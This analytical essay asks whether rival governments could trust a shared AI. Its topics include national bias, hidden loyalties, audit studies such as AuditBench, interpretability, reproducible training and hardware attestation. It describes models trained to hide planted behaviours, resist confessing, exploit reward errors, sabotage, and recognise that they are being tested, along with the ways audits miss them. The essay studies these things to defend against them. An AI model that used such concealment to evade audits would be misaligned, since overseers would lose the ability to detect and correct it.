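Developers can change how their models answer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash passed six of Ko's questions in Chinese and seven in English, and the later Gemini 3 Pro passed nine in Chinese and ten in English. That is an improvement by Ko's standard, but the Chinese government would consider it a change for the worse. Two governments would have to agree on how a model should answer before anyone could train it to answer that way.

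### Correcting for a known bias

The evidence suggests that national bias is not steady enough for users to measure it and adjust for it instead of removing it. In Chupilkin's test of policy scores, Gemini gave plans 85 out of 100 when they had American backing and 50 when they had Chinese backing. When Chupilkin asked for justifications, the score for the Chinese-backed plans rose to 69, while the score for the American-backed plans stayed at 85. An analyst who had corrected for the original gap by adding 35 points to every Chinese-backed plan would then have given those plans 104 out of 100.

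A correction could still work for one fixed task if the model, language and wording stayed the same and the governments had cases with known answers. Suppose inspectors opened 200 Chinese silos that the model had rated 80% likely to be full, and found missiles in 60% of them. Both sides could then treat a future rating of 80% as 60%. But at New START's rate of eighteen inspections a year, with one silo per inspection, this would take about eleven years. The governments would have to measure again after each update to the model, although they could reuse the same pictures if they kept them out of its training.

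Hiding which country a question is about may be simpler than adjusting scores. The penalties for Chinese backing came entirely from the name, so a model that never saw the name could not have applied them. The governments could crop silo images and remove the coordinates, although the terrain or the silo's design might still reveal the country. Neither method would reliably defend against a hidden loyalty, which could respond to a cue that nobody had thought to remove.

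## What audits and interpretability can show about hidden loyalty

If two governments cannot remove every cue that might trigger a hidden loyalty, they have to look for the loyalty in the model itself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls for research on how to do this. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper, such a loyalty may be narrow, where the model responds to one cue with one fixed action, or broad, where the model judges when and how to help the party it is loyal to.

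National bias and ordinary misalignment can produce the same wrong answers about a silo as a hidden loyalty, but only a hidden loyalty is deliberately created to benefit someone. Kwon and colleagues think the beneficiary gives defenders something specific to search for. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) count states among the likely attackers. They consider political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model because standard tests find it fairly easily.

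Auditors can't always tell whether a developer intended a model's apparent loyalty. In July 2025 people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, Grok had no hidden loyalty, because nobody had planted one, but its answers could have looked the same if somebody had. An audit can show what a model does without showing what the company's staff intended. A rival state would want to know both, since a company that planted one loyalty might plant another.

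### Testing the auditors

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the same kind of audit usually finds hidden behaviour when it exists. To measure this, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores answers during training. The model learned to do whatever it believed would score well, including things it had never practised. Three of the four teams that investigated it discovered this objective. Having the model write both sides of a conversation was useful because the lines it wrote for the user sometimes revealed things that its lines as the assistant did not.

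Auditors did worse in another game, in which a red team trained models to hide their abilities. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) reports that none of ten detection methods reliably identified those models.

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some versions flattered every user, some invented citations about AI safety, and some subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and combined each with two methods of training the model not to admit the behaviour, which gave four versions per behaviour.

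The auditing agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about what the researchers had planted. It succeeded if any guess was right. It audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, with results that included these:

| What the agent could use besides plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many text openings, written by a second AI, for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
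| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the second AI has chosen | 51.6% |
| Answers given while engineers push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they use only the model's outputs. They outperformed white-box tools, which use its internal activity.

The 58.0% is less encouraging than it looks. The winning tool found more than 80% of behaviours taught through documents, probably because continuing plain text resembles how those models learned. It helped much less with behaviours taught through example conversations. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and also received the stronger training against confessing. On these, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.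 A government planting a loyalty would presumably use the training method that makes it hardest to find.

The agent also had advantages that a real auditor would lack. It knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In a dispute between governments, each wrong guess could become a false accusation. But Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and a better agent or a human team with more time might find more.

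### The models that favoured Russia

The Russia-leaning models were among the harder ones to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues found that plain chat often failed to bring out the behaviour at all, which left the agent unable to identify it.

Even auditors who know what to look for may struggle. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened smaller versions of 13 AuditBench models for those that clearly showed their planted behaviour. For the Russia-leaning model, they told an AI judge to look for conclusions such as opposing aid to Ukraine or easing sanctions. Seven models passed, but the Russia-leaning one did not. Its preference may have been too weak to matter in the smaller version.

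Even a weak preference could change the finding about the silos. If the governments had agreed that the system should answer "full" only when it was more than 75% sure, raising its confidence from 70% to 76% would change the answer. Such a small shift would be hard to notice in any single answer.

Rivals have one advantage over the AuditBench agent, which had to consider every behaviour a model might have. Chinese auditors examining an American system would already suspect a loyalty to the United States, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits did poorly on narrow loyalties, and only somewhat better when the auditors knew the suspected beneficiary.

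Kane and colleagues' own method tests for a behaviour that auditors already suspect. The auditors retrain a small fraction of the model's adjustable numbers on blatant examples of that behaviour. A model that already has the tendency should learn it from less retraining than one that doesn't. Kane and colleagues tried this on Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. Retraining 5% of the numbers produced 64% of the effect of retraining all of them. The same retraining had no effect for two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in Qwen, raging at users and recommending hard drugs.

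The method is attractive for finding hidden loyalties because auditors don't need to know the cue that triggers the behaviour. Chinese auditors could train copies of an American system to favour the United States, China or Brazil and compare how readily each copy learned. If the copy trained to favour the United States learned much more readily, they would have a reason to investigate, although ordinary national bias might have the same effect. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and the seven AuditBench models they used did not include the Russia-leaning one.

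### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's answers using its activations, the numbers it computes while producing them. A single activation rarely means much, because the model represents each concept with many activations that it also uses for other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, tends to activate for a recognisable theme, such as computer code or government regulation, and researchers label it by that theme. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary words.

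The autoencoder and activation oracles both helped an auditing agent with some AuditBench models that were sceptical of AI regulation. Among the models that had learned this behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing, the agent found it in only one of 16 audits using plain chat. With the autoencoder, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight audits. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the best black-box tools. The agent did not always understand the clues, though. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

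A sceptical rival could accept the finding about regulation because it did not rest on the autoencoder alone. The autoencoder's features suggested a topic, and the model's answers then confirmed the suspicion. Any government could ask the same model the same questions, so it would not matter who had built the autoencoder.

Internal activity alone is weaker evidence. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* points out that loyalty to someone may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about them. A model that reads pictures of Chinese silos may well have active features for China. Auditors would need to show that the model treats China differently from comparable countries and that this difference affects its answers. They could suppress the feature for China while the model read a picture and see whether its answer changed from "full" to "cannot tell". If it did, the country's identity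 probably influenced the answer, but the test would not show whether anyone intended that influence.

The absence of suspicious features is even less convincing, because the dictionary may have no entry for the loyalty or may label it wrongly. An activation oracle is also a language model, so whoever trained it could have given it a loyalty too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments get their auditing tools from a different source than the systems they audit. Two rivals would probably each have to train their own auditing tools, and both would need access to the model's internals to do so.

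Confessions are also unreliable. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed their models' activity towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which helps explain why this tool did worse than plain chat. Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. It named the planted behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, and an agent equipped with it succeeded in 59% of audits, against 53% with the next-best tool. That comparison probably predates AuditBench's current results, which Sheshadri and colleagues produced after correcting a fault in some of their models. The add-on also often reported behaviours that a model did not have, so a government that wanted to reject its rival's system could easily use it to obtain a confession.

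### When the auditor is a rival

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this result came from a set of "politically sensitive questions".

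Another laboratory could repeat the test of malicious requests and largely settle any doubt about the result. The result on party narratives depends on who decides which answers are misleading, and Beijing is unlikely to let the US Department of Commerce, which oversees CAISI, make that decision. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed the danger of relying on foreign AI. Neither result is evidence of a hidden loyalty. A model that openly repeats its government's positions may have learned them from its training text.

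CAISI took more precautions when it tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026. It chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. The two sides still disagreed: V4 was level with American models released about two months earlier according to DeepSeek's figures, but about eight months behind according to CAISI's. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, which stops developers from training on the questions but also means DeepSeek can't check the result.

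The same evaluation found that V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. That finding is easier to believe from an American agency than from DeepSeek, just as Serbia could more easily believe a warning from Russia than one from NATO. By the same logic, Beijing would find a Chinese audit persuasive if it cleared an American system, but nobody in Washington would be persuaded by one that condemned the system unless it included questions that American engineers could put to the model themselves.

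Rival auditors may also want to steal the model. White-box audits work best with the weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Washington would therefore want to limit what Chinese inspectors could see, and Beijing could treat every limit as a sign that the Americans were hiding something. Kane and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt their existing retraining services for audits, so that auditors never receive the weights. The auditors would then have to trust the company to retrain the real model. Publishing the weights would remove the danger of theft, but the developer would lose control of the model.

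The two governments could instead test each other's auditors with an auditing game of their own. Each would plant behaviours in some copies of an agreed model and leave others clean, and the other side would have to say which were which. The clean copies would show how often an audit flags an honest model, which AuditBench can't measure because it has none. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an AI agent caught three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their intentions, and an audit that flagged half of all harmless models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both.

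Such a game would give both governments a shared estimate of how well their audits work against the concealment methods they were willing to show each other, though neither would want to reveal its best ones.

### Finding a fault and proving there is none

An audit can prove a fault with one slanted answer that both sides can reproduce, but it can't prove that a model has no hidden loyalty, however many good answers the model gives, because the loyalty may appear only on a question the auditors never ask. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in an audit may not do so in a crisis.

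Better tools may not close this gap. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that planted behaviour in some kinds of model can be infeasible to detect, even with full access to the model.

An audit that finds nothing still reduces suspicion, and it does so more if it reliably catches disloyal systems. In an earlier example, Beijing put the chance that an American-built system secretly served the United States at 30% and would accept no more than 10%. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 would be disloyal. If an audit caught 58% of those and never flagged an honest one, 126 disloyal systems and 700 honest ones would pass. A system that passed would still have a 15% chance of being disloyal. If the audit caught only 22.2%, the success rate for AuditBench's hardest models, that chance would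 be 25%, only slightly below the original 30%. The audit would have to catch about three-quarters of the disloyal systems to bring the chance below 10%.

A second audit could do this if it tended to miss different systems from the first. Two such audits that each missed 42% of disloyal systems would together miss about 18%, and Beijing's estimate would fall to 7%. Repeating the same audit would help much less, because it would mostly catch and miss the same models. With plain chat, the AuditBench agent identified the models that withheld help to protect animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but it rarely identified the ones that praised only Anthropic's researchers.

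## Open weights and proof of which system is running

Auditors can search a model thoroughly only if they have full access to it. A company that sells access over the internet can see a rival laboratory's questions, limit how many it asks and change the model during the audit. If the company publishes the weights instead, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Models released this way, called open-weight models, include DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, all from Chinese companies.

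### What a published model gives a suspicious state

If an American company publishes the weights of the silo-reading model and Beijing downloads them, no American host can see which pictures Chinese analysts submit or cut off the service in a crisis. Chinese engineers can test the model on millions of pictures, read its internal activity and retrain copies of it to look for a hidden loyalty. They can also keep using the exact version they tested, whereas customers of closed models cannot control which version they get. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) complain in *OPEN-1B* that companies can downgrade the model behind a paid subscription.

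A frozen model keeps its faults, and each repair creates a new version for both governments to test. Publishing the weights also makes cheating easier. China could run thousands of pictures of covers and dummy missiles through the model at home, then use whichever disguise most often produced the answer "empty". The United States could do the same for its own silos, so neither side would gain an advantage, but the findings would become less reliable for both.

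### What the weights leave out

Nobody can tell from a model's weights which texts or pictures it was trained on. Companies that publish weights often disclose little about the training data beyond its size, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a model, also called Apertus, whose training is fully documented. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. They trained it on 15 trillion fragments of text in 1,811 languages, and the larger version has 70 billion weights. Along with the weights, they released the training code, the scripts that prepare the training data, and copies of the model saved at intermediate stages.

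With a model like Apertus, American or Chinese engineers could search the training text for state media or count the articles about Taiwan. With only a model's weights, they would have to guess its sources from its answers. But full documentation limits a builder to material it can disclose. The Apertus team used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had opted out. A silo model built this way could not learn from the sharpest pictures, which come from spy satellites.

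The documentation also depends on the builder's honesty. A dishonest team could publish a clean dataset and secretly add poisoned documents during training. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Outsiders normally can't expose this by repeating the training, because even an honest repetition produces slightly different weights. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1,000 plus 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Different chips add in different orders, and the differences carry through the rest of the training, so a rival who got different weights could not tell whether rounding or tampering had caused them.

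### Repeating the training to check the record

Early on, researchers tried to work around the rounding. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which the builder saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the data used in between. An inspector starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and checks whether the result matches that next copy. Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original run, so the inspector repeats only selected stretches. Other researchers soon found ways to fake records that passed the original version of this check.

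In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed stronger checks. A model fits examples unusually well for a while after training on them, and one check uses this to help show whether a particular example was in the data. The checks caught every attack known from earlier work on such schemes. Donaghy and colleagues think checks like these could still miss a backdoor, because they give only probable answers.

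OPEN-1B removes the rounding problem. Gensyn, the company behind it, fixed the order of every addition, so anyone can repeat any of the model's 80,957 training steps on a different make of chip and get exactly the same weights. A single mismatch in a repeated step would be evidence of tampering or a fault. The method made training about five times slower. The model is also small, with 1.61 billion weights, and it averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for a similar model trained on ten times as much text. Gensyn says the software library that fixes the order is proprietary, so a suspicious government would want to inspect it or write its own.

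Cost may be less of an obstacle for a shared AI than for arms control between rival AI programmes. The 2023 proposals were meant to police large training runs by a rival that would want to keep its data and weights secret. Two governments sharing one system could agree to build it without secret data, and each could then repeat the entire training. Either government could easily afford to do this for a model like OPEN-1B, which took about a month to train on 48 chips.

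With fine-tuning, researchers have repeated training steps exactly on larger models. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers a company that fine-tunes a model for a client who doesn't trust it. The company seals a record of every training step before it learns which steps the auditor will check, and the auditor then repeats those steps. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

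If 5 of 200 training steps are false and the auditor checks 10 at random, the chance of catching at least one is 22.8%. Reaching 90% takes 74 checks. Concentrating on steps that look unusual can shorten or lengthen an audit. Compared with purely random checks, it cut the time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the cheat was to change how strongly the model learned from each step. It lengthened the audit by 38% when the cheat was to skip steps, because the skipped steps looked normal. A government that knew how its rival chose steps could cheat in whichever way looked normal, so it would be safer to repeat all 200.

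A successful repetition proves that the builder used the declared data, which may still be harmful. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of a company that openly declares harmful data. If American analysts had labelled doubtful Chinese silos as full, a perfect repetition would confirm that the model had learned from those labels. Beijing would still be better off, because its analysts could examine the labels one by one and dispute them.

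### If each side adapts its own copy

Open weights also allow each government to fine-tune the model. Beijing could try to correct an American bias by training its copy on pictures that Chinese analysts had labelled. Beijing might then trust its copy more, but Washington would have no reason to, and the two governments would again have two systems that could disagree.

Two governments that fine-tuned their own copies of the same open-weight model could at least trace disagreements between the copies, because any difference must come from the fine-tuning. If each government kept a sealed record of its fine-tuning, the other could repeat the process and look for the examples responsible. But a loyalty planted in the original weights could end up in both copies, as it could with the common base model that Goldstein and Salib propose.

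A single joint round of fine-tuning would avoid the split. Analysts from both countries could label the training pictures together and mark the ones they disagreed about as "cannot tell". Each country would then run the training on its own machines, and both governments would adopt the new weights only if the two results matched exactly.

### How governments treat a rival's open models

Open weights seem to make governments less wary of a foreign model, but not enough for them to rely on a rival's. In early 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices and Taiwan told its public agencies not to use them, both citing security. Much of the worry was that DeepSeek's service sends users' questions to China, which a downloaded copy of the model need not do. Later that year, Singapore's national AI programme used Alibaba's Qwen as the base for a version of its South-East Asian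 language model, but Singapore is not China's rival and had less to fear.

Open weights made it easier for CAISI to test DeepSeek V4 in 2026, but testing a model is not the same as relying on it. The release of Kimi K3 that year intensified the American complaint that Chinese firms copy abilities from American models, and publishing weights does nothing to settle that complaint. No government in these cases let a rival's model decide something that could seriously hurt it.

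### Detectors that two rivals must both accept

Even if both governments accept a set of published weights, each still needs to know that the machine producing the findings is running them. Arms-control engineers have worked on a similar problem with radiation detectors. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon, but the host country won't reveal the weapon's design.

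*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes the two checks that the detector needs. The host certifies the detector by making sure that it leaks no secrets. The inspector authenticates it by making sure that its readings are true and that nobody has altered it. Either check is fairly simple alone, but doing both is difficult. Whoever is last to examine the detector in private could tamper with it, so both sides want to go last.

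American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts tried to design such a detector in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) explains how it would work. Sensors would measure the radiation in detail, but an "information barrier" would release only yes-or-no answers to three questions: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium had the agreed composition, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The software would be as short as possible and sit in memory that nobody could rewrite. If anyone broke into the machine during a secret measurement, a separate "watchdog" would cut the power, erasing the data.

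The detector also had an open mode, in which inspectors could see the full readings from harmless samples. The designers kept the measuring equipment separate from the security controls, so it received no signal about which mode it was in. No such signal could therefore trigger false readings when the full readings were hidden from inspectors.

It is much harder to keep an AI from detecting when a case is real, because it might recognise a crisis from the date or the picture itself. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, uses "hidden switch" for a feature that makes equipment work properly in tests but give altered results in use, and warns that performance testing will not find one. A hidden loyalty with a secret cue is such a switch. Engineers can look for a switch in a detector by reading all of its short program, but they can't read a model's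 weights in the same way.

The secrecy also hid ordinary faults. Two American prototypes had intermittent problems in secure mode that did not occur in open mode. Because secure mode gave no diagnostic information, engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes. A shared AI that could answer only "full", "empty" or "cannot tell" would be similarly hard to repair.

The American and Russian governments ended the Trilateral Initiative in 2002 and declared it a success, but neither negotiated an agreement to use it. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a 2014 seminar report from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, lists authentication among the unresolved problems, because nobody had worked out how one party could authenticate the equipment without making the others doubt it.

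Britain and Norway began building a detector together in 2007. They wrote its software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in instructions close to the machine's own, to see which was easier to authenticate. The ordinary language is easier to read but needs a program called a compiler to translate it, and someone could have tampered with the compiler. Tolk recommends buying compilers and other parts anonymously, so that a rival cannot alter them before delivery.

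In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, the British hosts supplied and operated the inspection equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to the UK government (2012). The Norwegian inspectors were still unsure afterwards whether the hosts could fake a measurement, because security rules kept them from learning enough about the building and the containers. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) still describes the detector as a research tool after eight years of work by two allies. More encouragingly for rivals, it also says that states with very little trust in each other can still be highly confident of detecting cheating.

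### Taking machines apart at random

Random selection avoids the question of who examines the machine last. In MacArthur and colleagues' procedure, the two sides design the detector together, and the host then certifies several identical copies. The inspector chooses one at random for the inspection and takes one or more of the others home to examine however it likes. The host keeps control of the detector that will measure its weapons, and the inspector judges that detector by the copies it took home.

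Suppose the host has altered 5 of 20 machines and the inspector takes 4 apart. The chance that all four are unaltered is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17, or about 28%, so the chance of finding at least one altered machine is about 72%. Taking apart eight would raise this to 95%. Both figures assume that the inspector recognises an altered machine after opening it.

The host also needs the inspector to choose an altered machine for the inspection. If the four dismantled machines are clean, 5 of the other 16 are altered, which gives a 31% chance of choosing one. The trick therefore works only about 9% of the time (28% of 31%). Altering a different number of machines hardly helps:

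| Machines altered, out of 20 | Chance that the inspector finds one | Chance that an altered machine goes into use undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 62% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 72% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 96% | 2.7% |

Four is the host's best choice, and it still has a 62% chance of being exposed.

Random selection has practical limits. Tolk notes that examining a machine often destroys it, and that inspectors can't use random selection on a machine once it has measured a secret item. If they later became suspicious of a result, they could not open the machine that produced it. MacArthur and colleagues concede that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood".

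### Proving which model is running

Each government can check that it has the agreed weights without analyzing them. It computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and compares it with the agreed one. But a machine could be rigged to report the right hash while running a different model.

If both governments are allowed to see the evidence, the simplest answer is to extend the reruns in Cankaya's scheme for data centres to every finding. Washington would run the model on American chips and Beijing on Chinese ones, and a finding would count only if the outputs matched. The arithmetic behind OPEN-1B could make the outputs match exactly. Gensyn's software supports Nvidia and Apple chips and ordinary processors, so engineers would have to extend it to Chinese AI chips. They would also have to make any random choices in the model's answer the same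 in both runs.

Running the model twice won't work if one side can't see the evidence, or if the builder refuses to publish the weights. The governments would then need attestation, technical evidence that a machine is running the agreed software and weights. A protected part of the chip computes a hash of what the machine has loaded and signs it with a secret key stored there. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing the signed hashes from a model's evaluation and from its later use. Like the reruns, this would expose a swapped model but not a loyalty already in the agreed weights.

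If a chip's manufacturer kept a copy of its secret signing key, or a spy extracted the key, a different machine could sign false reports. Beijing would therefore have reason to doubt chips from an American company such as Nvidia. In 2024 Nvidia's version of this technology worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. The company has indicated that it would remove the one-chip limit, but the vulnerability to physical attacks matters more when the attacker may be a government.

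Mathematical proofs could avoid relying on the chip. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a company commits to a model before an auditor chooses the test questions, then proves how the model performs on them without revealing its weights. Producing a proof took 131 seconds for models with 13 billion weights, and checking one took less than half a second. The proof doesn't cover how the company trained the model.

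### Who would make the verification hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes tamper-resistant devices, called flexHEGs, that would go further than attestation on ordinary chips. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could inspect everything going in and out. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. The second processor could confirm that the chip was running the agreed model, but both governments would have to trust whoever designed and made it.

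Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest three ways for rival states to come to trust the same hardware, including expert review and joint design. Experts from many countries could review an existing design, which would be quick, but they might miss a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The rivals could instead design a new device together and make each other justify every choice.

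The remaining suggestion is to duplicate the parts. Every message would pass through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Several enclosures, each from a different bloc, could also be nested. A corrupt processor could then do little unless both blocs colluded. This suits a shared AI, which has two clear sides. Either side could shut the system down by making its own processor give a different output, but it could also do that by refusing to accept the findings.

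Somebody would still have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, staff from each bloc and thorough tests on about one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single altered device. That may be enough for policing a country's data centres, where cheating would often require many chips. But a shared AI might run on a few dozen chips, and altering one could be enough to corrupt it. The governments could afford to buy several times as many chips as they needed and take most of them apart to check for alterations.

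FlexHEGs don't exist yet. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that they would take two to five years to develop, and that a way to repeat parts of a rival's training in a data centre both sides trusted would take one to five. It also pointed out that inspectors with physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is already possible for a single shared AI. Engineers from both countries could buy ordinary computers anonymously, take some apart, load the agreed weights onto the rest and guard them together. But the machine they worked beside would hold both countries' evidence, and each government would worry about what the other's engineers might learn.

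## Keeping each side's secrets

A mediator is most useful when both sides tell it what they would never tell each other. Two governments may want the same thing without knowing it. In a review of 32 studies that Yang and Nyarko cite, negotiators who preferred the same outcome on an issue failed to get it in one in five agreements. Openness would help both sides, but each risks having its rival exploit what it reveals.

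A shared AI that heard both sides in private could spot such matches, but it would then hold both governments' secrets. Someone could steal them by copying its records or spying on it while it ran. Even if the machine were secure, a rival might be able to work out a secret from what the AI proposed.

### What a proposal gives away

Suppose two states share a river. The downstream state needs at least 40 units of water a year, and the upstream state will release at most 60. Each tells the AI its limit, and both know that the AI always proposes the midpoint, which is 50. The downstream state knows its own limit is 40, so it can work out that the upstream state's limit is 60. The upstream state can work out the 40 in the same way. The downstream state could now reject 50 and hold out for 59. Even if both accept 50, each will know the other's limit when they next negotiate.

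The AI could follow a different rule. The table shows what the downstream state would learn about the upstream state's limit if it initially knew only that the limit was between 0 and 100. Under every rule, the AI tells both states when no deal is possible.

| The AI's rule | What the AI says | What the downstream state learns about the limit | What the rule costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the midpoint | 50 | It is exactly 60 | Nothing, if neither state reopens the deal |
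| Say only whether a deal exists | Yes | It is at least 40 | The states must still agree on a number |
| Propose a random point between the limits | 47, for example | It is at least 47 | Luck decides who gains more |
| Add up to 15 units of random noise to the midpoint, in either direction | 52, for example | It is between 40 and 94 | One state will reject a third of the proposals |

The table assumes honest reports, although some of these rules reward exaggeration.

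Saying only that a deal exists reveals the least, but the states could still fail to agree on how to split the 20 units between their limits. The rule is also safe only if each state can use it no more than once. If the downstream state could keep submitting false minimums, it would get "yes" at 50, "no" at 75 and "no" at 62.5. After seven answers it would know the other state's limit to within 1 unit.

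A random proposal between the two limits is always acceptable to both states and averages 50, but neither state can check that it was random. An AI loyal to the upstream state could keep proposing numbers close to 40. Publishing the random number afterwards would expose this cheating, but it would also reveal the limits. Suppose the AI proposed 47, and the downstream state, whose limit is 40, learned that this was 35% of the way to the upstream state's limit. It could then work out that 7 units were 35% of the gap, so the gap was 20 and the upstream state's limit was 60.

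With 15 units of noise, the proposal can fall between 35 and 65. One state would reject a proposal below 40 or above 60, even though a deal was possible. With 5 units of noise, every proposal in this example would be acceptable, but a downstream state that heard 52 would know that the other state's limit was between 54 and 74.

Offers leak information in the same way, even without a mediator. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a limit near $3,000. In simulated negotiations, prediction programs that studied the offers came close to the hidden limit 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average. Adding noise, mostly to the early offers, cut the programs' success rate to 33% to 40%, but it also reduced the share of negotiations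 that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4% and made the talks take about 1.4 times as long. The programs had learned from offers without noise, and a rival's intelligence service would soon adapt to the noise.

Written terms can also reveal secrets. If an AI adds a deadline to its draft, each side may guess that the other asked for it. A mediator could hide such requests by putting the same kinds of terms in every draft. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment on the sale of a web address, 70 of the AI's 75 proposals set out when and how to pay and close the sale, so the presence of those terms revealed little about any one pair of negotiators.

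### Calculating with numbers that nobody sees

Cryptography can remove the need for a machine that holds both sides' secrets. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their secret inputs while revealing only the result. In one version, each party splits its number into random-looking pieces. The two river states could calculate their midpoint as follows, keeping only the last three digits of every sum:

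1. The downstream state splits 40 into 713 and 327, which add up to 1,040, or 40 without the thousand. It keeps 713 and sends 327 to the upstream state.
2. The upstream state splits 60 into 855 and 205. It keeps 855 and sends 205 to the downstream state.
3. The downstream state adds 713 and 205 to get 918. The upstream state adds 855 and 327 to get 1,182, or 182.
4. They exchange these totals, which add up to 1,100, or 100. Half of that is 50.

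The upstream state learns nothing about the 40 from the piece it receives, because 327 is a random number. Multiplying and comparing numbers takes more messages, but engineers can build any calculation from such steps. Secure computation hides the secrets from the machine, but the advice can still reveal them, because the result is still 50 and each state can work out the other's limit from it. Secure computation could also make the random rule safer, because both states could supply random numbers and draw the proposal jointly without either seeing the whole draw.

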